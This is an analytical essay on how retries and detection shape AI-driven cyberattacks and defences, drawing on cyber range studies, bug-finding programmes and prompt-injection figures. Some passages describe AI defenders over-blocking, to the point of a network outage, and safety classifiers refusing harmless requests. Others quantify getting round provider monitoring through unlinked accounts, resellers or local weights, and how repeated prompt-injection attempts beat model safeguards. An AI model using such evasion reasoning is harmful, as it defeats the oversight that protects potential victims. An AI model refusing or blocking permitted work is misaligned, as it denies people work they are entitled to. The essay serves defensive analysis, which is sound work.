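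An attacker can try to act before the warnings go out by striking all 100 targets at once. This allows only one attempt per target before the warnings, so the attacker would succeed once on average and have a 63% chance of at least one success.

*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a common standard for alerts about attacking agents. It also proposes decoy systems designed to attract these agents. Decoys can raise d sharply. If a fifth of the systems an intruder tries are decoys that always raise the alarm, and any alarm ends the campaign, the chance of success in the example drops from 9.2% to 2.8%.

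Shared software can also help the attacker. A method that works on one target may work on all the others that run the same program, so the first success can raise p close to 100% for the rest until the flaw is fixed.

### Tries the target can't see

The detection formula applies only to exposed tries, which touch the live system. The target cannot notice a hidden try, such as practice on the attacker's own copy of a program or a search through public code. For hidden tries, d is zero, so only cost and the attacker's ability to recognise success limit their number.

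Detection can matter much less when an attacker can practice out of the target's sight. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 tries on a copy of the system has a 95% chance of finding an attack that works there. If such an attack also works on the live system 80% of the time, the overall chance that the first exposed attempt succeeds is 76%. If the attacker made all the tries on the live system instead, the chance of success would be 9%.

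The same applies to part of a longer attack. In the earlier chain, nine steps each succeed on 50% of tries and one succeeds on 1%. If the defender notices 10% of failures at every step, the attack succeeds 3.9% of the time when all the tries are exposed, and 42% of the time when the attacker can solve the hard step in private and carry over the result.

How much an attacker can practise on a copy of the target depends on how closely the copy matches it. Anyone can obtain a widely used program, so the exploit-writing that Heelan studied is easy to repeat without the target noticing. A company's network is harder to copy, because the attacker doesn't know its layout, passwords or staff habits. Defenders can also make a good copy out of date by changing the live system.

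### AI defenders on a live network

Most tests of hacking skills, including AISI's ranges, have no active defenders, so evaluators can't use them to estimate d. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against the same networks with and without an AI defender.

In the defended runs, the attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. The defender knew the network and had administrator passwords, while the attacker had to explore the network and gain access on its own. On the company and military networks, the defender also started 30 minutes before the attacker.

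| Network | Attacker alone | Defender | Attacker against defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | 6 of 6 flags | On one computer | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 computers | 6 of 6 flags | Covering all computers | None |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 flags | On one computer | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 flags | Covering all computers | None |
| Company network | 11 of 13 computers | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 computers |
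| Company network | 11 of 13 computers | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 computers |
| Military exercise | 16 computers | Either model | None |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that defenders cut attacker success to between 0 and 55%. The upper figure matches the company network with Opus 4.6 as the defender, where the attacker took six computers instead of 11. The range leaves out the weaker results in the table. A defender on one computer barely helped in the 30-computer network, because the attacker went around it. On the company network, alias2-mini didn't reduce the attacker's gains.

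Some of the defenders' successes are also less impressive than they look. On the 30-computer network, they stopped the attacker by blocking traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable, which an employer would regard as an outage. On the military network, the attacker took 16 computers without defenders present, but this required about 48 hours over five sessions. The defended runs, in which it took none, lasted only about seven and five hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, the attacker took only three computers, so part of the fall from 16 to zero reflects the shorter time.

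The defenders also made serious mistakes. On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed the users' passwords but left the factory passwords on its monitoring tools, and the attacker found a new administrator password in the logs. The defence still tripled the time the attacker needed, from about four hours to 12. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took two hours. But four hours in, the smaller model locked itself out of its machine by switching off password logins before setting up another way in, and it could do nothing more.

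In the formula, d must therefore be the chance that the defender both notices a failure and stops the attacker. If the defender notices 10% of failures but only half of its responses work, the attacker's chance of success in the example rises from 9% to 17%.

These percentages are a weak basis for generalising. Only four networks had defenders, and the researchers ran each defended set-up on the company and military networks only once. The attacker was noisy even when told to be stealthy, so the results probably overstate how easily defenders notice an intruder. The researchers also have a commercial interest. Most work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the company and military networks.

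*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from much the same group, used those two networks again. Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five known hacking groups against each of the two defender models. The attacker took over between 2 and 12 computers in all ten experiments on the company network. In all ten on the military network, the defence held or the two sides reached a stalemate.

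Early detection didn't predict which side would win. In the experiment with the quickest detection, the defender noticed the attacker after eight minutes, but the attacker still took over every computer. In another, the defender never noticed the attacker, who had full control within 84 minutes. On the military network, one attacker made more than 80,000 login attempts, which all failed even though the defender never noticed them. The military network seems to have differed from the other one mainly in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It was divided into sections that kept the attacker at the edge, so even unlimited retries achieved nothing.

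Balassone and colleagues found that changing the preset passwords on security tools before the attack helped most. But these results come from the same two networks and the same attacking model, which is weaker than today's best, so they add little evidence about other systems.

Neither study penalises the defender for disrupting ordinary work, but *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) does include a penalty for defensive actions. The agent with the best overall score came first largely because it intervened more cautiously than the others and so incurred lower penalties. A defender who shuts down the network at every suspicious login can push d close to 100%, but this disrupts honest users' work every day.

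This burden may be one reason attackers can experiment more freely. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from David Chismon of the NCSC that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose agent crashes a server loses one opportunity, while a defender whose agent does the same has harmed the organisation it was supposed to protect.

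### The model's provider as a second observer

An attacker can practice on a private copy of the target's system without the target noticing. But if the attacker uses a model that runs on the provider's servers, the provider can see every request. It can link requests that look harmless on their own, apply stricter rules to a suspicious user and eventually close the account.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several such measures for GPT-6 Astra. The model's safeguards use context from more than one conversation, and OpenAI monitors higher-risk accounts more broadly. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An attacker who fails repeatedly may therefore have a lower p as well as fewer attempts.

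Closing an account ends the campaign only if the attacker can't open another. Suppose the provider flags 5% of attempts, including ones that would have succeeded, and closes the account at the first flag. An attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt then has a 16% chance of success per account. With ten accounts that the provider doesn't connect, the chance of at least one success rises to 82%, because each account works like an independent target.

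Closing accounts at the first flag would also punish many honest users. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. A provider that waits for several flags wrongly closes fewer accounts but gives attackers more attempts.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on their own computers. The developer then sees no requests, has no account to close and can't withdraw the model. When people use a commercial model through an illegal reseller, the provider may see only the reseller's account. According to Martin, the NCSC named both cheap open models and illegal resellers as reasons for falling attack costs.

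Downloadable models are usually less capable, which matters more when the target can notice failed attempts than when it can't. For example, a commercial model might succeed in 5% of attempts and a downloadable one in 1%. When the target can't notice failures, the commercial model's user has a 49% chance of success if the provider flags 5% of attempts and closes the account at the first flag. The downloadable model's user can make 300 unobserved attempts, which gives a 95% chance. Against a live target that notices 10% of failures, the chance is 34% with the commercial model, before counting the provider's detection, and 9% with the downloadable one.

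The gap in hacking ability between downloadable models and the best commercial ones may not last. AISI found in July 2026 that it was smaller than in 2025, when downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind. AISI warned that this didn't show whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### "The defender needs only one detection"

Security practitioners sometimes reverse the IRA's maxim, pointing out that a defender needs to detect an intruder only once. The intruder therefore needs all-k success, because every action has to go unnoticed. If an intruder takes 30 actions inside a network and each has a 5% chance of giving them away, the chance of staying unnoticed throughout is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

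Inside a network, successful actions can attract attention as well as failed ones, so a more reliable model can still be detected, although it may need fewer actions. Skill at evasion therefore still matters, and Astra showed almost no improvement over Sol at evasion in Irregular's tests (52%, compared with 51%). These scores are success rates on a set of challenges, so they can't be used directly as values of d.

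The reversed maxim holds only if the defender can recognise the one detection that matters. Irregular points out that defenders must find real threats among failed attacks and ordinary traffic, and that thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack. For example, a monitor might examine 100,000 actions a day, 20 of them by an intruder. If it flags half of the intruder's actions and 0.1% of the rest, it produces ten real alerts and about 100 false ones. If analysts have time to check only a fifth of the alerts, each of the intruder's actions has a 10% chance of being found.

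Across 20 actions, that still gives the defender an 88% chance of finding the intruder by the end of the day, which may be too late if the attack takes 84 minutes.

Which maxim applies therefore depends on the stage of the attack.

| Stage | What failures or actions reveal | Which maxim fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on a private copy | Nothing to the target, though a provider may see the requests | The attacker needs one success |
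| Entry to any of many organisations | Each target sees only its own part | The attacker needs one success, unless warnings spread quickly |
| Entry to one chosen organisation | Failures can end the campaign | Neither; the balance of p and d decides |
| Movement inside the network | Successful actions can also raise an alarm | The defender needs one detection, if the response works in time |
| After theft or destruction | Detection may limit further harm | The attacker has already had the one success |

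One operation may include several of these stages. An attacker who fails fifty times in private may lose only computing time, but a single failure noticed inside the network can undo all the progress made so far. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries is therefore most useful for the work the target cannot see. For the rest, an attacker who needs one particular target may still want a far more reliable model or a skilled person.

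## Defensive uses that can retry and those that cannot

Defenders can also retry some of their work in private. A company looking for bugs in software it hasn't released can run an AI system a thousand times, discard 999 useless results and fix the bug that the other run found. But the same company can't let the system lock out 999 honest employees to stop one intruder. A model that usually fails may therefore be very useful for some kinds of defence and harmful for others.

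| Defensive use | Many private tries? | What shows success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs before release | Yes | A test that reliably triggers the bug |
| Testing one's own network | Yes, on a copy | Access that the tester shouldn't have |
| Writing candidate patches | Yes | The bug is gone and the program still passes its tests |
| Sorting live alerts | Several judgements, if there is time | Often nothing until much later |
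| Isolating a machine or deciding who gets access | No | Damage or complaints afterwards |
| Installing a patch on a running system | Rarely | The system keeps working |

The first three uses have most of the features that make repetition useful to an attacker: each try takes few resources, a verifier can check the result, and failures do little harm. The main difference is how many successes the user needs. One good patch can fix a bug, but a program is rarely safe after only one bug is fixed.

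For the last three, the defender can often repeat the judgement but not the action. A hospital can ask a model ten times whether a server looks compromised and compare the answers, but it can't try disconnecting the server several times and keep the best outcome.

### Finding and patching bugs

The US defence research agency DARPA tested the first kind of work in its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, reports that teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. The organisers planted bugs in the programs, so they knew how many there were to find.

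In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA reports that they found 86% of the planted bugs and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The teams patched 80% of the bugs they found. An earlier count in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* used 70 planted bugs, which lowers the shares found and patched to 77% and 61%.

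These scores are pooled, so a bug counts as found if any of the seven finalists found it. Even so, nine of the 63 were missed by all seven systems. The teams also found 18 real bugs that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such bugs, but nobody knows how many they missed.

The often-quoted $152 is the cost per successful result, according to DARPA's presentation, and a result could be a demonstration of a bug, a patch or an assessment of a bug report. Total spending was $359,000, so the teams must have had about 2,400 such results, many of them presumably for the same bugs. They found 72 distinct bugs, planted and real, at a cost of about $5,000 each. In a follow-on scheme that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

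Google runs a similar system, Big Sleep, on its own software every day. Big Sleep is an AI agent that reviews new changes to V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and writes a test for any bug it finds. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared six months of Big Sleep's reports with those of Fuzzilli, a fuzzer (a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs and checks for crashes).

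| April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Of those, reports that led to a fix and weren't duplicates | 45 | 37 |

Either system can look better, depending on the row. Many of Big Sleep's early reports were about configuration faults with little effect on security, while many of Fuzzilli's seem to have been duplicates. Groß doesn't compare the cost per bug because Google hasn't tuned either system for cost.

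About a quarter of the bugs appeared in both sets. Groß thinks this method underestimates the overlap, which was roughly 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. By either figure, each method found many bugs that the other missed. A defender who has already run one method many times may therefore gain more by trying the other than by repeating the first.

### From a bug found to a bug fixed

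Finding a bug protects users only after someone confirms it, writes a patch and gets users to install it. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, shows how large the gap between these stages can be. The project gives companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

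| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Patch installed by most users | Unknown |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to the software's maintainers without the outside check. The other 1,862 came from the confirmed findings, which leaves about 4,100 confirmed findings that Anthropic hadn't reported. Some of these may be duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners lack the capacity to report every bug they have confirmed.

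The firms reviewed only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. The 94.2% includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. It therefore measures how often the model describes a real flaw, but a maintainer may care more about how often a report is worth acting on.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, calls Glasswing a staggering failure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) because only 217 findings were marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 counts only findings with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the broader count of 629 includes every reported finding for which maintainers have released a fix. The choice of count also changes the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between September and November, but the broader count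 rose by 208 from the September figure of 421 cited in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Even by the broader count, the models produced about 57 new candidates for every new fix.

VulnCheck's criticism of quality is stronger. Garrity found that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. By November, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19 and accepted six, all six of low severity. One project is a small sample, but its developers had to examine every report they rejected.

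People fix bugs much faster in their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs sent to them. Companies using Anthropic's security tool on their own software patched more than 2,100 bugs of all kinds in three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The dashboard omits fixes that partners make in their own products, so the 629 patches understate the project's results.

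Patch writing can also benefit from repeated attempts. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a system for Chrome in which one agent writes several candidate fixes and a second chooses between them. Two Chrome versions released in 2026 contained fixes for 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes a similar service for open-source projects. It tests every patch in isolation, and Google engineers review the patches before maintainers see them. The tests are useful but imperfect verifiers, because a patch that passes may still miss part of the problem.

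Installing the patch is different, because a faulty update can break working systems. Google is testing two security releases a week for Chrome. If each release had a 99% chance of causing no serious fault, the chance of a full year without one would be only 35%. An organisation can reduce the damage by installing an update on a few machines first, but the others remain exposed in the meantime. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports a case in which security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure.

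Suppose a defender finds 90% of the bugs in a program, confirms 90% of those, patches 80% of the confirmed ones and gets 70% of users to install each patch in time. The average user is then protected against about 45% of the bugs. Unlimited search could find every bug, but that would raise the average user's protection to only about 50%.

### Bugs that survive the search

Even a long search can miss most of the hard-to-find bugs. A bug that an AI system finds in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of being missed in all 300 runs of a search, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A bug that it finds in 0.1% of runs has a 74% chance of being missed. If a program contains 100 bugs like the second, about 74 will remain after the search.

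An attacker who then makes as many runs as the defender has a 26% chance of finding each of the 74 bugs the defender missed, and can expect to find about 19. The chance of finding none is less than one in a billion. An attacker who makes only ten runs has about an even chance of finding at least one. The defender would need about 7,600 runs to have a 95% chance of finding all 100 bugs first.

This calculation assumes that an attacker could use any of the bugs. If only five of the 100 were useful in an attack, an attacker with 300 runs would have a 66% chance of finding one that the defender had missed. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. That may be because few of them are useful to attackers or because the fixes came in time.

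An incomplete search can still make attacks more expensive. Suppose the program also contains 100 easier bugs, each of which the system finds in 1% of runs. Before the defender's search, an attacker could expect to find 1.1 bugs per run. Afterwards, about five of the easier bugs and 74 of the harder ones remain, and the attacker can expect to find 0.12 per run. Each bug therefore costs about nine times as much to find. This matters most against attackers with small budgets.

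It also assumes that both sides find the same bugs equally easily. If they use similar models in similar ways, the defender removes the bugs that the attacker would have been most likely to find. An attacker with a different method may still easily find bugs that the defender missed, as the limited overlap between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli suggests. Google partly addresses this by scanning Chrome's code with several models, and it repeats the scans because a model doesn't find the same bugs every time.

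The overlap between two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many bugs are left. Suppose two independent searches find 40 bugs each, with ten in common. The second search found a quarter of the first one's bugs, so it probably found about a quarter of all bugs. That suggests a total of 160. The two searches found 70 different bugs between them, which would leave 90 undiscovered. The estimate is too high if the searches tend to find different bugs, and too low if they tend to miss the same ones.

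### The defender's advantages

The defender can start searching for vulnerabilities before the attacker has access to the code. In May 2026 alone, Big Sleep and CodeMender, an agent that repairs code, stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching the released version of Chrome. When a company develops software in private, an outside attacker has no chance to search the code before release. Open-source projects have a smaller lead because anyone can read a change as soon as it is public.

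The developer of a program usually knows more about it than an attacker does. Google gives its agents Chrome's full history of changes and past vulnerabilities, along with developers' notes on which parts of the program should trust which others. If such knowledge made each run ten times as likely to find a given bug, it would help the defender about as much as ten times as many runs.

A single fix can protect every user who installs it and make an attacker's earlier work useless. In July 2025, Google reported that Big Sleep and the company's threat researchers had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Google believed they were about to use it.

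Defenders can also remove a whole class of bugs at once, as Anderson recommended in 2001. Google, for example, is moving parts of Chrome to programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Combining this approach with a longer search can bring a large benefit, as the example with 100 hard-to-find bugs shows.

| What the defender does | Chance that an attacker with 300 runs finds a remaining bug |
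|---|---|
| 300 runs | Nearly 100% |
| Removes 90 of the bugs as a class, then makes 300 runs | 88% |
| 3,000 runs | 73% |
| Removes 90 of the bugs as a class, then makes 3,000 runs | 12% |

Either measure alone leaves the attacker likely to succeed. A defender who judged them separately might decide that neither was worth the money.

### Ten attacks in a million events

Monitoring a live network is harder because nearly all the events are harmless. Suppose a million events include ten malicious ones, and an AI system detects 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would raise about ten correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts would be real. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 84 hours to check them all.

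The defender could ask the system to judge each event again. The effect depends almost entirely on whether the second judgement repeats the errors of the first.

| Rule for raising an alert | Attacks detected | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two must agree, independent errors | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Two of three must agree, independent errors | 10.0 | 3 | 77% |
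| Two must agree, one false alarm in ten recurs | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Any number must agree, identical errors | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |

In the fourth row, the second judgement removes 90% of the false alerts, but more than nine in ten of the remaining alerts are still false. The model is likely to repeat some errors, because an administrator's unusual but legitimate login may look suspicious each time it reads the record.

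Majority voting helps when a model's errors are random and it is right more often than wrong about a given event. If each independent judgement is correct 80% of the time, a majority of five is correct 94% of the time. But if an intruder's activity looks so ordinary that each judgement is correct only 40% of the time, the majority is correct only 32% of the time. Attackers have a reason to look for such cases, and if they can obtain the same model, they can search in private.

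A second opinion is more useful if it draws on different evidence. The analyst might ask the employee whether they logged in, which can reveal an error that more votes on the original record would not correct. Google does something similar with bug reports by giving a "critic" agent a separate context from the agent that found the bug. That probably removes some shared errors, but two agents built on the same model may still miss the same things.

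Time also limits repetition. A model has time to make ten one-minute judgements about a suspicious payment due tomorrow, but ten minutes may be too long when an intruder is moving through a network. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. It doesn't report how many legitimate payments the model flagged, so we can't tell from this case whether the bank could rely on the model's judgement every day.

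Tests of AI agents defending simulated networks showed that an action can go wrong even when the alert behind it is correct. Even a system that makes the right decision 99% of the time will probably make at least one mistake in 100 incidents. An organisation may accept that if mistakes are easy to reverse, as with a ten-minute account lock. It would probably want a person to approve any action that could shut down a hospital or a factory.

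### Safeguards that face repeated tries

The safeguards on an AI model belong in both groups. Before release, developers can attack them in private as often as they like and fix the weaknesses they find for every user at once. After release, the safeguards have to handle each request as it arrives, while an attacker may try hundreds of times.

The same is true of an agent's resistance to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5. It reports that 0.41% of adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded against that model, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

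If these are success rates per attempt, the results per scenario again depend on how evenly the successes were spread across scenarios. The table gives lower figures for the case where all the successes fell in a few scenarios and higher figures for the case where they were spread evenly.

| Model | Success per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | 0.4% to 56% |
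| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | 2% to 99% |

Fable 5 is about five times better per attempt, but it would be less than twice as good per scenario if every scenario were equally difficult. An attacker who learns from each failure might exceed even the higher figures. To keep the chance of success in 200 independent attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.005%, roughly one-eightieth of Fable 5's.

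Rankings don't settle the question either, because the best model on a prompt-injection benchmark may still fail in many scenarios if the attacker has enough attempts. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on such a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the newer model as the company's most robust so far on an external test of this kind.

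A second safeguard can greatly reduce the risk if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose a separate monitor misses one in ten of the attacks that get past the model. An attack success rate of 0.41% per attempt then falls to 0.041%, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls from 56% to 8%. If the monitor misses every attack that the model misses, the chance stays at 56%. Developers can also limit the number of attempts by closing accounts, but this doesn't limit how many users' agents read a malicious web page, which may be thousands.

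The September system card also reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, meaning a way past its safeguards that would allow the most serious kinds of misuse. The more failed attempts the testers made, the stronger the evidence that no such jailbreak exists.

Stricter safeguards also block more honest users. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its stronger hacking skills, and expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests. These classifiers wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. If a provider receives ten million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means it wrongly blocks 10,000 of them. Some of those may come from people trying to find and fix bugs before an attacker exploits them.

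## What unreliability at ordinary work shows about danger

An AI agent that often fails at routine office work may seem too clumsy to be dangerous. The reasoning behind this has four steps:

1. The agent fails at many long tasks in ordinary work.
2. Harmful operations are also long tasks and need many of the same skills.
3. The agent will therefore fail at many harmful operations too.
4. An attacker gains little from a tool that often fails.

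The last step is the weakest, because an attacker who can make many attempts may need only one success.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

Writers who discuss the gap between capability and reliability usually make a weaker claim than this inference. In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that a system that does a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of it but not reliable at it. They doubt that the methods that got it to 90% will get it to 100%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

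In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use the gap to help explain why businesses adopt AI slowly. They also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth a company's money. That expectation is close to the inference, but it concerns accidents at companies that bear the losses from their own mistakes.

They treat misuse separately. They put more trust in defences outside the model, such as email filters, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or a scam. That argument doesn't depend on the model failing often.

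Commenting on the International AI Safety Report, the security company NCC Group said it was reassuring that AI systems couldn't yet launch fully autonomous cyberattacks, but that the risk remained because attackers already used AI for large parts of their work. AI systems have since carried out fully autonomous attacks in AISI's tests, at least on simulated networks.

### The case for the inference

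Poor recovery from errors makes an agent worse at attacks as well as at ordinary work. An agent that loses track of a customer's refund halfway through will probably lose track of an intrusion too. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial agents both legitimate tasks and known attacks on web applications. Grok Build carried out the fewest attacks and completed the fewest legitimate tasks. Malformed or abandoned commands caused its failures at both.

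Criminals also have reasons to want dependable tools. Their time costs money, and some have a reputation to protect. A gang that demands payment to restore a victim's files will find it harder to collect from later victims if its software can't restore the files.

For much of 2026, the record of real attacks also seemed to support the inference. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that cyberattacks had not yet risen comparably. If unreliable agents were so useful to criminals, one might have expected more attacks.

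### Who pays for the failures

The case is weaker than it looks because employers and attackers don't bear the same costs. Let V be what a user gains from a success, c the cost of an attempt, including checking the result, and L the user's own loss from a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average gain per attempt is pV − (1 − p)L − c. The user breaks even when:

- p = (c + L) / (V + L)

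The table gives the break-even success rate for four users who each gain $1,000 from a success.

| User | Cost per attempt | Own loss per failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose agent deals directly with customers | $10 | $2,000 | 67% |
| Company whose employee checks every result first | $60 | None | 6% |
| Fraudster with many possible victims | $10 | None | 1% |
| Intruder who loses access worth $2,000 after a failure | $10 | $2,000 | 67% |

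An agent that succeeds 5% of the time is worthless to the two companies but profitable for the fraudster. c stays low when tries are cheap and successes are easy to recognise. L stays near zero if the attacker can move on to any other target after a failure and the victims bear the cost of errors.

An unreliable agent can do more harm than a reliable one when its failed attacks also damage their targets. Suppose each failure does $2,000 of damage, for example by crashing a server. At a 2% success rate, the fraudster spends $500 on 50 attempts for each success and keeps $500 of the $1,000, while the 49 failures cost other people $98,000. At a 50% success rate, there is one failure per success, which costs them $2,000.

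Defenders, unlike attackers, suffer the consequences of their own errors. Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC said some company boards would see little difference between an outage caused by their own security staff and one caused by an intruder.

### Failures that an attacker wouldn't mind

An attacker may also accept some results that an employer would count as failures. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. Three unnamed models worked through 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for new employees and handling refunds. The institutes scored separately whether each run completed the task and whether the agent handled sensitive data properly.

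In Singapore's runs of the six tasks the Korean institute designed, Model A met every requirement of the task in 40 of 56 runs, or 71%. It did so while also following every data-handling rule in only 12 of the 56, or 21%. A company that has to protect its customers' data would probably judge the agent by the 21%, while someone who didn't care what it leaked could use the 71%.

Some of today's agents also do some ordinary work reliably. The three agents that Yang and colleagues tested completed between 76% and 83% of all attempts at 50 legitimate web workflows. But the interface they used supported only 42 of the 50, and the rest counted as failures. On the supported workflows, their success rates were therefore between about 90% and 99%. The tasks were short, with at most 15 commands each, but an argument that assumes agents fail at ordinary work no longer applies to these agents on such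 tasks.

### When unreliability does protect

The inference from unreliability to low danger is sound when the attacker has only one try. If an operation needs a year of preparation and can't be repeated, an attacker who relies on an agent with a 20% success rate will probably waste the year. An attacker with enough money would do better to hire a skilled person.

It also holds for a single target whose defender notices every failure and shuts the attacker out. The attacker then gets only one attempt, so an agent that is unreliable for an employer is unreliable for the attacker too.

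Sustained operations are the third case. Suppose a spy needs an agent to stay hidden in a network for 90 days, and one serious mistake would expose it. If the agent has a 99% chance of avoiding such a mistake each day, it has about a 40% chance of lasting the full period. At 95%, that falls to about 1%. A manager would probably be happy with an employee who made a serious mistake on one day in a hundred, so this spy needs a more dependable agent than many employers do.

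However, few operations consist only of parts that can't be repeated. The spy's agent may be too unreliable to stay hidden for 90 days but still useful for finding a way in, if it can search in private. A person can then take over. The agent's unreliability protects against that operation only if the attacker has nobody who can do the part that can't be repeated.

### From little help to under $20

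Two RAND studies show how quickly evidence for the inference can go out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared people using chatbots with AI agents on the same capture-the-flag challenges.

In the first study, both novices and people with technical backgrounds had eight hours and access to the leading chatbots of August 2025. AI help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Anyone who believed that unreliable AI posed little danger could have cited this result.

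RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model charges totaled less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and intervened only minimally, to get around processes that had stopped responding.

The later study used newer models and had an agent do the work instead of advising a person, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. A novice who follows a chatbot's advice may mistype a command or fail to recognise an error message. An agent can read the message and try again at once. Part of the unreliability in 2025 may therefore have come from the person rather than the model, which would make it a poor guide to what the model could do alone.

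At this low price, an attacker can afford many failures. Even if they had to repeat the whole set of challenges 50 times to get one success on each, it would cost less than $1,000.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress another model had made on a target, which saved time and money. They warn that attackers could do the same with systems that were only partly repaired after an incident. Such an attacker would do better than benchmark scores suggest, because a benchmark normally starts from an untouched target. If evaluators don't reset the target completely between attempts, a later success may partly result from an earlier attempt, and the attempts are no longer independent.

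### A hundred runs against the same target

Most studies of AI attackers before 2026 ran each model too few times to measure its reliability. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) cites a survey in which studies usually ran each model between one and ten times. Erdem ran four older models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable server with three services, and counted a run as a full success if the model broke into all three.

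| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Few failures |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Overloaded servers at Anthropic |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Reached the limit of 25 rounds |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | Declared the attack finished too early |

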